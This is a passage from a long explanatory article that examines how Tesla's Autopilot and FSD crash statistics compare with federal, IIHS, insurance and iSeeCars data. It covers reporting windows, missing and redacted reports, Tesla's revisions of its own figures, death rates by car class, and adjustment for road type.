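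At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. FSD might move into the wrong lane before a junction, and the driver might take over and crash eight seconds later while trying to move back. NHTSA would require a report if the crash was severe enough, but Tesla would leave it out of FSD's record. NHTSA's 30-second window would also include a crash in which a driver turned FSD off, drove normally for 25 seconds and then ran a red light, although the software probably had nothing to do with it.

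The longer window suits a regulator looking for defects, which would rather read some irrelevant reports than miss a relevant one. Thirty seconds may be too long for a crash rate, but five is probably too short, because, as Koopman notes, drivers can take much longer than that to respond to an unexpected danger. Tesla's choice therefore favours FSD, but only Tesla has the data on how many crashes fall between the two limits.

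### Crashes that leave no data

Tesla counts crashes using data its cars send automatically, but a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was catastrophic. Police still record such crashes, so the national average includes them. Their absence from Tesla's counts makes its cars look safer in the comparison, especially for the most severe crashes. This matters less when comparing Teslas with FSD on and off, since both groups lose some crashes this way.

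Even when a car sends crash data, the company sometimes fails to produce them. According to Koopman, Tesla said in the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, that it did not have a crash report the car had sent.

Tesla has also filed reports late. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after finding many crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. The rules required Tesla to report most of them within one or five days of learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA followed up in October 2025 with a formal request for information (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Late reports make the most recent federal counts too low. They would affect Tesla's published crash rates only if the same fault also kept crashes out of those figures. Koopman argues that any claim based on Tesla's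 crash data is suspect until the audit ends.

### Fault and missing police reports

Tesla and the federal baseline both count crashes regardless of who caused them, which Koopman calls good practice. If anything, this works slightly against FSD, because software can't prevent every crash in which another driver hits a car waiting at a traffic light. The unavoidable crashes stay in both rates and pull the ratio toward 1, even if FSD prevents many of the avoidable ones.

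Leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault would create a bigger problem, because the manufacturer often decides who was at fault. General Motors, for instance, claims zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, its partial automation system, but Koopman points out that this is not a crash rate.

Tesla departs from its own rule in the European dashboard, which reports zero collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of testing by Tesla engineers. At the 2025 North American rates, FSD would have had about 0.6 collisions in that distance, major and minor combined, so zero would be unsurprising even if collisions with other causes were included.

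Fault can be hard to establish even with a full investigation. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. A researcher counting at-fault crashes might blame whoever hit the stopped car and overlook why it had stopped.

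The baseline undercounts crashes because drivers do not report all of them to the police, and this makes Tesla look worse by comparison. By the NHTSA estimates that Tesla cites, drivers report about 40% of crashes with only property damage and 68% of crashes with injuries. In the general federal sample, 72 of every 100 reported crashes involve only property damage and 28 involve injuries, so those 100 represent about 220 actual crashes (72 ÷ 0.40 + 28 ÷ 0.68).

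The gap is probably much smaller for severe crashes. If airbag crashes went unreported as often as injury crashes in general, the national rate would be about 1.5 times as high as it appears, and Benedetti's threefold advantage would become 4.4-fold. That probably overstates Tesla's advantage, since a crash that fires an airbag is harder to ignore than one that causes a sore neck. Even so, anyone who corrects the baseline for the tow-away mismatch should also allow for crashes that were never reported to the police.

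### Tesla's revisions of its past figures

In January 2023 Tesla changed the crash rates in its old quarterly reports. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared archived copies of the reports from before and after the change.

The original reports had three categories: Autopilot on, Autopilot off with active safety features, and Autopilot off without them. The revised reports had only two, with and without Autopilot. Tesla said it had found events in which no airbag or other restraint had fired, crashes it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. These are legitimate reasons to correct a dataset. The Autopilot rates changed only modestly. Changes in individual quarters ranged from an 11% drop to a 13% rise, and the average was a 3.6% drop.

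The change in the rates without Autopilot is harder to explain. Automatic emergency braking comes on by default whenever a Tesla is started, and a study of cars of various makes found that 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on. Most driving without Autopilot should therefore have belonged in the old category for driving with active safety features, which averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles. But the new combined rate averaged 72.3, close to the 69.7 for driving without those features.

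A combined rate must lie between the two rates it combines. Tesla's revised rate, which combines manual driving with and without active safety features, was higher than both in eight of the 11 quarters Goodall could check. Goodall attributed this to Tesla's reclassification of crashes. In the first quarter of 2020 the revised rate did lie between the two, but its value implies that Teslas drove 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them. On Tesla's European dashboard for 2025, by contrast, manually driven Teslas with active safety features covered about 156 times as many miles as those without. The dashboard sorts cars by their equipment, but the older reports may have used a different rule.

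The revision made Autopilot look better. When the rates are averaged over the 11 quarters, the original figures show Teslas on Autopilot going 1.8 times as far per crash as Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The revised figures show them going 2.6 times as far as Teslas without Autopilot. For the first quarter of 2021, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 4.7. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data and an unusual way of classifying crashes, and concluded that nobody could choose between them without more information from Tesla. Tesla has since changed its categories again, so the revision is mainly of historical interest.

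### Why nobody can calculate a good death rate

The severity of a crash is harder to dispute when someone dies, but Tesla's safety report omits both deaths and injuries. Tesla says that injury reports are "inconsistently provided through voluntary reporting by drivers" or unavailable because of health privacy laws, according to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. An airbag sensor cannot detect whether anyone died, but Koopman replies that Tesla must report known deaths to NHTSA, can count the lawsuits it receives, and could use records from its own insurance business to estimate injury rates.

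The federal reports do include deaths. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires makers of partial automation to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. The airbag can be in any vehicle involved, whereas Tesla counts a major collision when its own car's restraints deploy. Manufacturers also had to report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away (NHTSA, 2022), but since June 2025 this requirement has applied only to more highly automated vehicles.

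These reports are a poor basis for a death rate because they contain no mileage, most give the severity of injuries as unknown, and the public versions often don't identify the system. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative. According to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla has told regulators that publishing the information would harm it financially, according to *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), a summary of Electrek's analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Because Tesla also redacts the software version, readers of the public files cannot tell an Autopilot crash from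 an FSD crash.

Even a report of a fatal crash may not give the number of people killed. According to 快科技's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), each report records only the most seriously hurt person, so a crash that kills three people looks the same as a crash that kills one.

Unofficial tallies of Autopilot deaths differ widely. Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death* counted 65 Autopilot deaths by November 2025, including two with FSD. A separate anonymous site, Tesla Death, counted 104 Autopilot deaths and six FSD deaths by October 2026. The extra eleven months are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both sites rely heavily on news coverage, and local reporters often don't know whether a driver-assistance system was on.

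### Reported crashes in 2026

Tesla had reported 3,763 crashes involving Autopilot or FSD by July 2026, about 85% of the industry's reports of driver-assistance crashes. This share does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than others. Lambert believes that Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's customers. NHTSA also warns that manufacturers whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes than those that must wait for customers to call.

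Tesla reported 269 crashes for the first half of 2024, 476 for the first half of 2025 and 826 for the first half of 2026. The latest increase came even though the reporting criteria no longer include crashes that qualify only because a vehicle needed a tow.

Crash reports grew by 77% between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, while the miles that customers drove with FSD on Tesla's newest hardware grew fivefold. Part of the growth in miles came from new cars replacing older ones, and the reports also cover Autopilot, so the two trends cannot show whether the crash rate rose or fell.

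*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) gives a total of 236 crash reports for July 2026, a monthly record. Four of the crashes were fatal, two in California and one each in Maryland and Minnesota, and they killed seven people. In Maryland, a rideshare Model 3 turned left across a motorcycle's path, killing both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla. Tesla marked all four reports "Verified Engaged". Under NHTSA's definition, this means that the system was on, or that someone tried to turn it on, within 30 seconds of the crash. It does not establish that the software was steering at impact or caused the crash.

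Lambert identified these crashes by converting the time in each federal report to local time, then matching the time, city, vehicle and fatal outcome with police accounts. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) later described a crash in New Jersey that killed a man in August. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three in November. Tesla Death lists seven fatal crashes under "Autopilot" between 19 June and 22 October 2026, including the four from July.

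The four July crashes show how uncertain any death rate would be. The site Tesla Death lists them all under Autopilot, but the public federal reports do not show which system was on. Customers had driven 8 billion miles with FSD by February 2026, so the site's total of six FSD deaths would give a rate less than a tenth of the national average. If FSD was on in all four July crashes, both the total and the rate would roughly double.

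## Comparing with cars of the same class, age and price

Outsiders can calculate a reliable death rate for a whole model of car, but not for driving with Autopilot or FSD on. Federal records identify the vehicles in every fatal crash, and registration data show how many of each model are on the road. IIHS combines the two about every three years. Its rates can be used to compare a Tesla with another new car at about the same price, and they show how low death rates can be in cars without Tesla's software.

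### Why new, heavy, expensive cars have low death rates

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8. Koopman notes that Tesla partly acknowledges this gap in its fine print, describing the average vehicle as more than 12 years old and often without effective safety features. Almost every new car is safer than the average vehicle, so this does not set a Tesla apart from other new cars.

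The latest rates show how well recent cars protect their drivers. According to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), 37 drivers of recent models died per million vehicle years, while 53 drivers died in the vehicles those models collided with. IIHS thinks this is mainly because the other vehicles were often older and less protective. The gap is larger for crashes between vehicles, because the 37 includes drivers who crashed without hitting another vehicle. Among 2017 models, only about 22 of every 36 driver deaths came in crashes between vehicles, according to figures reproduced by a driving school in *What are the Safest Luxury Sports Utility Vehicles?* If that share still holds, more than twice as many drivers die in the other vehicle as in the recent one in these crashes.

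Weight is part of the explanation. Suppose a car weighing 2,000 kilograms and one weighing 1,000 kilograms meet head-on, each at 40 miles an hour, and lock together. Momentum is conserved, so the wreck moves in the heavy car's direction at

(2,000 × 40 − 1,000 × 40) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 13 miles an hour

If a collision between a heavy car and a light one changes the heavy car's speed by 27 miles an hour and the light car's by 53, the light car's driver is much more likely to die. Electric cars carry heavy batteries, which gives a Tesla an advantage over a petrol car of the same size.

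Crash tests do not measure this advantage. In its front crash tests, IIHS runs each vehicle into a fixed barrier at 40 miles an hour, so the energy of the impact depends only on the vehicle's own weight. The results are useful for comparing cars of similar size. IIHS's *2023 Tesla Model Y AWD* lists the top rating for the Model Y in all four crash tests, but many competing cars also do well.

New cars also have automatic emergency braking. On 2 December 2026, IIHS reported that carmakers had reached the last milestone of their voluntary commitment to fit it, the one for the heaviest pickups and vans. Automatic braking therefore gives a Tesla an advantage over a 13-year-old car but little or none over a new one. It can also lower a reported crash rate without preventing crashes. Koopman, in *Debunking Tesla "Safest Car On The Road" claims*, cites Goodall's observation that Tesla left out crashes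 below 20 kilometres an hour while the comparison data included them. Tesla would therefore not count a crash in which the car braked from 40 to 15 kilometres an hour before hitting something. Koopman credits the resulting improvement to automatic braking, not Autopilot.

Expensive cars also have lower death rates than cheap ones. IIHS reports separate rates for ordinary and luxury vehicles in six size classes, and the luxury rate is lower in all six.

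| Size class | Ordinary, deaths per million vehicle years | Luxury, deaths per million vehicle years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midsize cars | 67 | 29 | 0.43 |
| Large cars | 104 | 26 | 0.25 |
| Small SUVs | 38 | 28 | 0.74 |
| Midsize SUVs | 24 | 17 | 0.71 |
| Large SUVs | 26 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Very large SUVs | 20 | 13 | 0.65 |

Price matters here only as a proxy for other differences between cheap and expensive cars, including their drivers and equipment. IIHS suggests that inexperienced drivers more often choose cheaper vehicles, and that people who work double shifts or several jobs may drive more miles a day than affluent owners do. IIHS also noted in the previous edition of its report, *Latest driver death rates highlight dangers of muscle cars* (2023), that crash avoidance systems were usually standard on luxury vehicles but optional on nearly all the models with the worst records.

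Price is only a proxy for the kind of driver a car attracts, so two cars that cost about the same can have very different drivers. IIHS pointed out that entry-level American muscle cars, with 275 to 305 horsepower, were not much more powerful for their weight than an Audi A4 or a Mercedes E-Class, with 241 to 252. Yet the muscle cars were among the deadliest models and the luxury cars were among the safest. IIHS attributed the difference to image, since Dodge and Chevrolet promote their muscle cars with talk of racing, while Mercedes promotes comfort. Tesla promotes both comfort and fast acceleration, so it is not obvious which kind of driver it attracts.

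Tesla's own crash counts do not show that its owners crash less than other people. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have a major collision about as often as the average US vehicle has a reported airbag crash. Teslas from before 2014, which have no active safety features, travel 776,000 miles per major collision off the highway, while Tesla's figure for the average US vehicle is 505,000. Koopman suggests that better drivers, easier surroundings or missing reports could explain the difference. But if Benedetti's correction for tow-away crashes, a factor of 3.3, also applies off the highway, the average vehicle travels almost 1.7 million miles per airbag crash, and the old Teslas look worse than average. The driver of a new Tesla may be safer than most mainly because the car protects its driver well in a crash, not because it crashes less often.

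### How IIHS calculates a driver death rate

IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026) describes the method behind the July 2026 figures. IIHS first sorts vehicles by model, body style and drivetrain. It calculates separate rates for the two-wheel-drive and four-wheel-drive versions of a car, because people use them differently and the four-wheel-drive version usually costs more.

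To calculate rates for 2023 models, IIHS then adds data from model years back to 2020 if the design did not change in a way that affects safety. A change in dimensions or weight, or the addition of automatic emergency braking, would rule out the earlier years. Pooling model years gives a larger sample, but for a Tesla it also mixes software versions, since the company sends updates to cars already on the road.

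Exposure comes from a count of the vehicles on the register on 1 July each year. IIHS uses only the years after the model year, because the July count misses cars that sell later in the year and does not show how long a new car has been on the road. A 2020 car can therefore contribute up to four vehicle years (2021 to 2024) and a 2023 car only one. If a carmaker sold 10,000 cars in each model year and all of them stayed on the road, the total would be

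10,000 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 100,000 vehicle years

This total is just enough for the model to get its own rate, because IIHS requires either 100,000 vehicle years or 20 deaths. If the carmaker had redesigned the car for 2022, only the last two model years would count, and the total would drop to 30,000. IIHS still includes models that meet neither threshold in the averages for their class. According to Voronoi's *Highest and Lowest Driver Death Rates by Vehicle Model*, 182 models and variants qualified in 2026.

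The death counts come from NHTSA's record of fatal crashes for 2021 to 2024. IIHS leaves out police cars and other government vehicles because the registration data do not include them. It counts only driver deaths, because every car on the road has a driver, while the number of passengers varies. It then divides the deaths by the vehicle years to get the raw rate.

The last step adjusts for the age and sex of the drivers:

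adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 + 1.48P) ÷ 1.30

P is the share of the dead drivers who were women aged 25 to 64. Women of that age have a relatively low risk of dying in a crash, so a model that many of them drive will have a low raw rate even if the car is no safer than others. The formula corrects for this by counting each of their deaths as 1.9 deaths and every other driver's death as 0.77. If these women were about 20% of the dead drivers, the rate hardly changes. A raw rate of 20 becomes 15 if none of the dead drivers were women of that age, and 27 if half were.

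The adjustment is rough for models with few deaths. When only five drivers have died, if one more of the five is a woman in that age group, P rises by 20 percentage points and the adjusted rate rises by more than a fifth of the raw rate. The IIHS formula does not account for how fast or how far people drive, drinking, or where people live.

IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model* gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's rate, which is the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The interval is often wide because deaths are few. A model of average risk with 100,000 vehicle years would have fewer than four driver deaths. Among 2017 models, the four-wheel-drive Lexus NX 200t had no driver deaths, but its interval ran from 0 to 28. The Volvo XC60 4WD had a rate of 29, with an interval from 0 to 66. The XC60's rate was 5 for 2020 models and 7 for 2023 models. Volvo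 may have improved the car, but with an interval that wide, the drop could also be due to chance.

### The July 2026 results

The average for all 2023 and equivalent earlier models was 37 driver deaths per million vehicle years. The Kia Rio had the highest rate, 170, followed by the Nissan Versa with 164. Six models had no driver deaths at all:

- Audi Q7 4WD
- BMW X7 4WD
- Chevrolet Tahoe 4WD
- Mercedes-Benz GLB-Class 4WD
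- Mercedes-Benz GLE-Class 2WD
- Toyota Tundra CrewMax 4WD

Five of these are SUVs, four of them luxury models, and the Tundra is a large pickup. None has Tesla's software. A carmaker can therefore report a rate of zero over four years without a system like FSD, although a rate of zero does not mean zero risk. Very large luxury cars had the lowest rate of any class, at 7.

The average has changed little in recent editions, from 36 for 2017 models to 38 for 2020 models, after a low of 28 for 2011 models. IIHS linked the rise in the 2023 edition to an increase in road deaths nationwide. Rates for some classes have changed more than the average. Midsize luxury cars rose from 23 in the 2023 edition to 29 in the 2026 edition, and large luxury cars from 21 to 26. Comparisons between models should therefore use rates from the same edition, because comparing a Tesla's rate from the 2023 edition with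 its class average from the 2026 edition would make the Tesla look safer than it is.

No Tesla is among the 20 models with the lowest driver death rates in July 2026, or among the 20 with the highest. The lowest 20 end at 7 and the highest 20 begin at 81, so any Tesla with its own rate falls between those figures. Carscoops' *The Truck With The Highest Death Rate Is Dangerous To Everyone* (2026) wrongly put the Model Y among 16 vehicles with no driver deaths. IIHS counted six such models, none a Tesla.

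### Choosing peers for a Model Y

A good peer for the Model Y is an SUV of similar size, weight and price, from the same model years and with the same drivetrain, though no peer will match on everything. IIHS classes the Model Y as a midsize luxury SUV, so choosing peers from that class matches body type, size and, roughly, price. Restricting the comparison to 2020 to 2023 models controls for age. An electric SUV such as the Ford Mustang Mach-E would match the weight better than a petrol one, although Ford is not a luxury brand.

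Tesla chose sensible peers for its cars when it compared ownership costs in its Impact Report for 2025. *特斯拉发布影响力报告*, an article by 于 and 云 (2026) for the Chinese news site ifeng, describes how Tesla compared the Model Y with the BMW X3 and the Model 3 with the Mercedes C-Class. But for crashes, the same report compared Teslas using driver assistance with the US average, and put their rate of major collisions at one eighth of that average.

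Midsize luxury SUVs had 17 driver deaths per million vehicle years, compared with an average of 37 for recent models. A Model Y exactly as safe as its class would therefore look 2.2 times as safe as the average recent model, even if its software had no effect. If its rate were 25, it would be 32% below the average for recent models but 47% above the rate for its class.

It would be a mistake to compare a Tesla only with famous competitors from the top of the ranking. The Porsche Macan 4WD had a rate of 4, the BMW X5 4WD 5 and the Volvo XC60 4WD 7. All three are midsize luxury SUVs, a class that averages 17, so other models in it must have much higher rates. Comparing a Tesla only with these three holds it to the standard of the best in the class, and some of the lowest rates are probably partly due to luck because there were so few deaths per model.

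Benedetti's threefold advantage for FSD and Autopilot is in airbag crashes, while the 2.2-fold class advantage is in deaths. A heavy car with a strong structure prevents many deaths but few airbag deployments, so the class advantage is probably smaller in airbag crashes than in deaths. It would therefore also be wrong to divide three by 2.2 and conclude that the software makes a Tesla 1.4 times as safe.

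### Three Teslas and their classes

Informed for Life's *The Tesla Safety Paradox*, a page on a private car-safety site, lists the IIHS rates and intervals for three Teslas from the 2023 edition, which covers 2020 models. IIHS puts the Model 3 among midsize luxury cars, and Informed for Life compares the Model S with large luxury cars.

| Tesla, 2020 models | Driver death rate | 95% interval | Class average | Ratio to class | Ratio to all models (38) |
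|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 2WD | 15 | 0–33 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Model 3 4WD | 52 | 9–96 | 23 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Model S 4WD | 17 | 0–33 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The two-wheel-drive Model 3 and the Model S were safer than the average recent model, probably not by chance, because both intervals end below that average of 38. Neither differed clearly from its own class, because both intervals include the class average. Some petrol cars did better, including the Lexus ES 350 (midsize luxury) and the four-wheel-drive Mercedes E-Class sedan (large luxury), which both had no driver deaths in the same edition.

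The four-wheel-drive Model 3 had more than twice the death rate of its class, which critics could use as evidence that Teslas are dangerous. That would also go too far, since its interval includes 23 as well. Informed for Life guesses that this rate reflects about 16 deaths, but an interval as wide as 9 to 96 implies only five or six. (In the usual approximation, the interval extends 1.96 × rate ÷ √deaths on either side of the rate.)

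The same approximation gives about three deaths for the two-wheel-drive Model 3 and four for the Model S. Together, the three Tesla models would have had 12 or 13 driver deaths in roughly 540,000 vehicle years, or about 23 per million. This rough reconstruction from rounded figures suggests that Teslas of that period had about the same driver death rate as other luxury cars, and a lower one than the average recent model.

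Informed for Life instead gives Tesla a brand average of 46, which it calls 21% above the national average. An average of 46 would be possible only if four-wheel-drive Model 3s made up more than 80% of the vehicle years, but their share was probably about 20%, judging by the widths of the intervals.

Both versions of the Model 3 could run the same driver-assistance software, so the software is an unlikely reason for the gap between 15 and 52. Informed for Life suggests several others. The four-wheel-drive group combines the Long Range version, at $46,000 to $48,000, with the Performance version, which costs about $10,000 more and reaches 60 miles an hour in 3.1 seconds. Four-wheel-drive cars also sell better in snowy states. With so few deaths, the gap could also be mostly due to chance.

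Other makes also show large differences between versions of the same car. In the July 2026 figures, the two-wheel-drive Volkswagen Atlas had 94 deaths among drivers of other vehicles per million vehicle years, while the four-wheel-drive Atlas had 13. Among midsize luxury SUVs, this rate ranged from 7 for the BMW X3 2WD to 100 for the Cadillac XT5 2WD. Comparing a car with a single peer can therefore be very misleading, even when the two are almost the same car.

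Other-driver deaths matter for a claim about public safety, because a heavy car can protect its own driver while putting other drivers at greater risk. In the July 2026 figures, very large pickups had a driver death rate of 24 and an other-driver death rate of 110. In the 2023 edition, the two-wheel-drive Model 3 had an other-driver death rate of 21, below the average of 53 and the same as that of the Audi A4 4WD, a petrol car in the same class.

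### Insurance claims

Insurance claims far outnumber deaths, so they can give steadier comparisons between models. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, collects these claims and publishes results by make and model. The results cover damage to the insured car, damage to other people's property, and injuries.

Koopman has cited these results twice. In the article on the "safest car" claims, Koopman wrote that no Tesla ranked in the top ten in any category, and that a comparison some years earlier had put a new Tesla level with Koopman's own Volvo, which was more than ten years old. In 2025, Koopman called Tesla's record for injury and medical claims "lackluster". These judgments come without published ratios, and missing the top ten is weak evidence, because most good cars miss it. But the results count against the claim that a Tesla is the safest car on the road. If driving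 a Tesla cut the risk of a crash by a factor of ten, or even three, its owners would surely make unusually few injury claims.

Injury claims are more useful for comparing safety than the total cost of claims, which depends on repair prices as well as crashes. A car that rarely crashes can still be expensive to insure if its bodywork costs a lot to repair. Some people also don't claim for minor damage, but they are less likely to ignore an injury.

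Another insurance study suggests that Teslas should ideally be compared with other electric cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared nine vehicles sold in both electric and conventional versions between 2011 and 2019, according to Teslarati. Injury claims for drivers and passengers were more than 40% lower for the electric versions. The weight of the battery probably explains part of this, although people who chose an electric version in those years may also have driven differently. If the finding holds for newer cars, a Tesla could have 40% fewer injury claims than similar petrol cars and still be no better than a typical electric car.

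### The iSeeCars ranking

In November 2024, the car-search company iSeeCars published a ranking that made Tesla look like the most dangerous brand in the United States. It listed Tesla at 5.6 fatal accidents per billion miles, twice the average of 2.8, with the Model Y at 10.6 and the Model S at 5.8.

The ranking does avoid two weaknesses of other comparisons. It covers only 2018 to 2022 models, so it does not compare new Teslas with old cars of other makes. It is also meant to measure risk per mile, which IIHS does not measure.

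The iSeeCars death rates depend on mileage estimates that nobody else can check. The company used federal records to count cars in which an occupant died, then divided by mileage estimated from its own data on more than 8 million vehicles, but it did not publish the mileage for each model. If the estimate for a model is half the true mileage, its calculated death rate will be double the true rate. According to Informed for Life, Tesla's vice-president Lars Moravy called the study "clickbait" and gave higher mileage figures that would halve Tesla's rate from 5.6 to 2.8, the overall average. Tesla has an interest in a lower rate, but it also collects mileage data from its own cars.

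Some of the results for other makes look wrong too. iSeeCars put the Honda CR-V Hybrid, a family SUV, at 13.2 fatal accidents per billion miles, the same as the Porsche 911 and nearly the same as the Chevrolet Corvette. Three other small hybrid SUVs, from Toyota, Ford and Hyundai, are among the 20 models with the lowest driver death rates in the July 2026 IIHS figures. It is more likely that iSeeCars underestimated the CR-V Hybrid's mileage than that the car is as deadly as a sports car.

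iSeeCars' rates for Teslas are also hard to reconcile with those from IIHS. At 12,000 miles a year, the Model S's 5.8 fatal accidents per billion miles would be about 70 per million vehicle years. IIHS put the Model S at 17 in its 2023 edition, with an upper limit of 33. The Model Y's 10.6 would become 127, enough to tie for the fourth-highest rate in the July 2026 edition. The Model Y sells far more than enough to be included in that edition but is not among the 20 worst models, so its rate can be no higher than 81. Both results could be right only if people drove their Model Ys less than about 7,700 miles a year, or if other differences explained the gap. For example, iSeeCars counted crashes that killed only a passenger and covered earlier years.

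Tesla's place at the bottom of the ranking is uncertain. Kia was second to last with 5.5, so a 2% error in either brand's mileage could have reversed their order. iSeeCars published no confidence intervals and did not adjust for drivers' age or sex.

iSeeCars' analyst, Karl Brauer, attributed the high rates mostly to driver behaviour and driving conditions, since most of the cars on the list had excellent crash-test ratings. InsideEVs went further and wrote that the Model Y "has a distracted driver problem". That may be true, but iSeeCars did not measure distraction. The ranking is poor evidence that Teslas are dangerous, and no evidence at all about Autopilot, because iSeeCars did not separate crashes with the system on from crashes with it off.

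### What rates per vehicle year leave out

IIHS calculates driver deaths per million registered vehicle years, which doesn't account for how far each car is driven. Suppose drivers of a luxury SUV cover 9,000 miles a year, drivers of a small car cover 15,000, and both cars have three driver deaths per billion miles. IIHS would give the SUV a rate of 27 and the small car a rate of 45, although the risk per mile is the same. Some of the advantage of luxury vehicles may therefore come from lower mileage. Comparing two luxury models reduces this problem, but Tesla owners might still drive more or less than BMW owners. Correcting for the difference would require reliable mileage data for each model, which Tesla has for its own cars.

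The rates also cover all of a car's driving, with the software on or off. This removes one source of bias, because a death still counts in the model's record if the driver switched the system off before a difficult junction. But it also makes the software's effect very hard to detect. Koopman divided Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles by the 2.9 million US cars equipped for it and got about 2,200 miles per car. At 12,000 miles a year, a Tesla of average age has covered about 49,000 miles, so FSD accounts for less than 5% of them. If FSD halved the risk on those miles, the model's death rate would fall by about 2%, for example from 17 to 16.6. If it doubled the risk, the rate would rise only to about 17.8. Neither change would be noticeable with intervals as wide as the Model 3's. Autopilot covers additional miles, so its effect could be larger, but it would also be hard to detect.

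Matching by class, age and price is therefore more useful to a buyer than to a regulator. A buyer gets the whole car, including its weight, structure and software, and can compare its record with those of other cars at the price. But that record also reflects how other owners drive, which IIHS emphasises accounts for much of the difference between models. A cautious driver who buys a Dodge Challenger faces less risk than its death rate of 125 suggests, and a reckless driver would still be unsafe in a Volvo.

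The rates also describe cars and software that are several years old. The July 2026 edition covers deaths up to the end of 2024, in models no newer than 2023. Tesla redesigned the Model 3 for 2024, according to IIHS's *2026 Tesla Model 3*, so the edition has no rate for the current version. FSD has also changed since then, and customers now drive many more miles with it.

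## Adjusting for the roads on which the system is used

According to Tesla's November 2025 safety page, cars using FSD (Supervised) travel 7.3 times as far per major collision as the average US vehicle. The page also separates highways from other roads, and FSD's advantage is smaller on both. By the numbers Koopman quotes, FSD travels 8.9 million miles per major collision on highways and the average vehicle travels 1.5 million, a factor of 5.9. On other roads, the distances are 2.9 million and 505,000 miles, a factor of 5.7. The combined factor is higher than either because FSD does a larger share of its driving on highways than the average vehicle does, and all cars crash less per mile there.

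Standardisation removes the effect of differences in the mix of roads each group drives on. The analyst takes each group's crash rate on each type of road and recalculates the overall rates as if both groups drove the same mix.

### How much risk differs between roads

Pennsylvania counts crashes, deaths and miles separately for four kinds of road. The table shows the 2024 figures from the state transportation department's yearly booklet, *2024 Pennsylvania Crash Facts and Statistics* (PennDOT, 2025). The Turnpike is a toll motorway. Like the interstates, it has limited access, meaning drivers enter and leave by ramps and meet no junctions.

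| Road | Share of miles | Crashes per million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnpike | 7% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 6.9 |
| Interstates | 19% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 10.1 |
| Other state highways | 58% | 1.33 | 1.53 | 11.5 |
| Local roads | 17% | 1.72 | 1.20 | 7.0 |

Americans might call any of the first three a highway, yet a mile on the other state highways was about six times as deadly in 2024 as a mile on the Turnpike. In 2023, it was 6.5 times as deadly (1.68 against 0.26), according to PennDOT's *2023 Pennsylvania Crash Facts and Statistics*. Koopman got the same ratio of 6.5 from the 2019 edition. A few deaths can change the ratio noticeably, because the Turnpike had only 16 in each of the last two years. Four more in 2024 would have lowered it from 5.9 to 4.8.

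Local roads have the most crashes per mile, but other state highways have the most deaths. A crash on a state highway is about 1.6 times as likely to kill someone as one on a local road, probably because traffic is faster. These two categories only roughly match rural roads and city streets. Pennsylvania sorts roads by who maintains them, so a state highway can run through a town centre and a local road can be a country lane.

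The gap between road types also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses data from SHRP 2, the study of recorded driving behind the 2021 benchmarks. Minor crashes were 4.3 times as common per mile off freeways as on them. For crashes serious enough to report to the police, or worse, the ratio was 2.0. Crashes that set off an airbag were slightly more common on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26 elsewhere, but these rates are based on only about nine crashes in total.

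An analyst therefore has to adjust for road type using rates for the same kind of crash that the carmaker counts. Adjusting airbag crashes with a ratio for minor parking collisions, for example, will overcorrect.

### Goodall's adjustment of Autopilot's record

Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, applied this kind of adjustment to Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. The results apply to Autopilot as it was then, when drivers used it almost entirely on fast roads, and can't be applied directly to FSD.

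Goodall compared Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. This avoids the national average, which is based on a different definition of a crash. Over the 11 quarters, Tesla's figures averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.7 without it. The rate ratio is 0.57, so Autopilot appeared to cut crashes by 43%.

Tesla did not publish which roads these miles were driven on, so Goodall estimated this from an unpublished study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. Goodall treated these roads as freeways.

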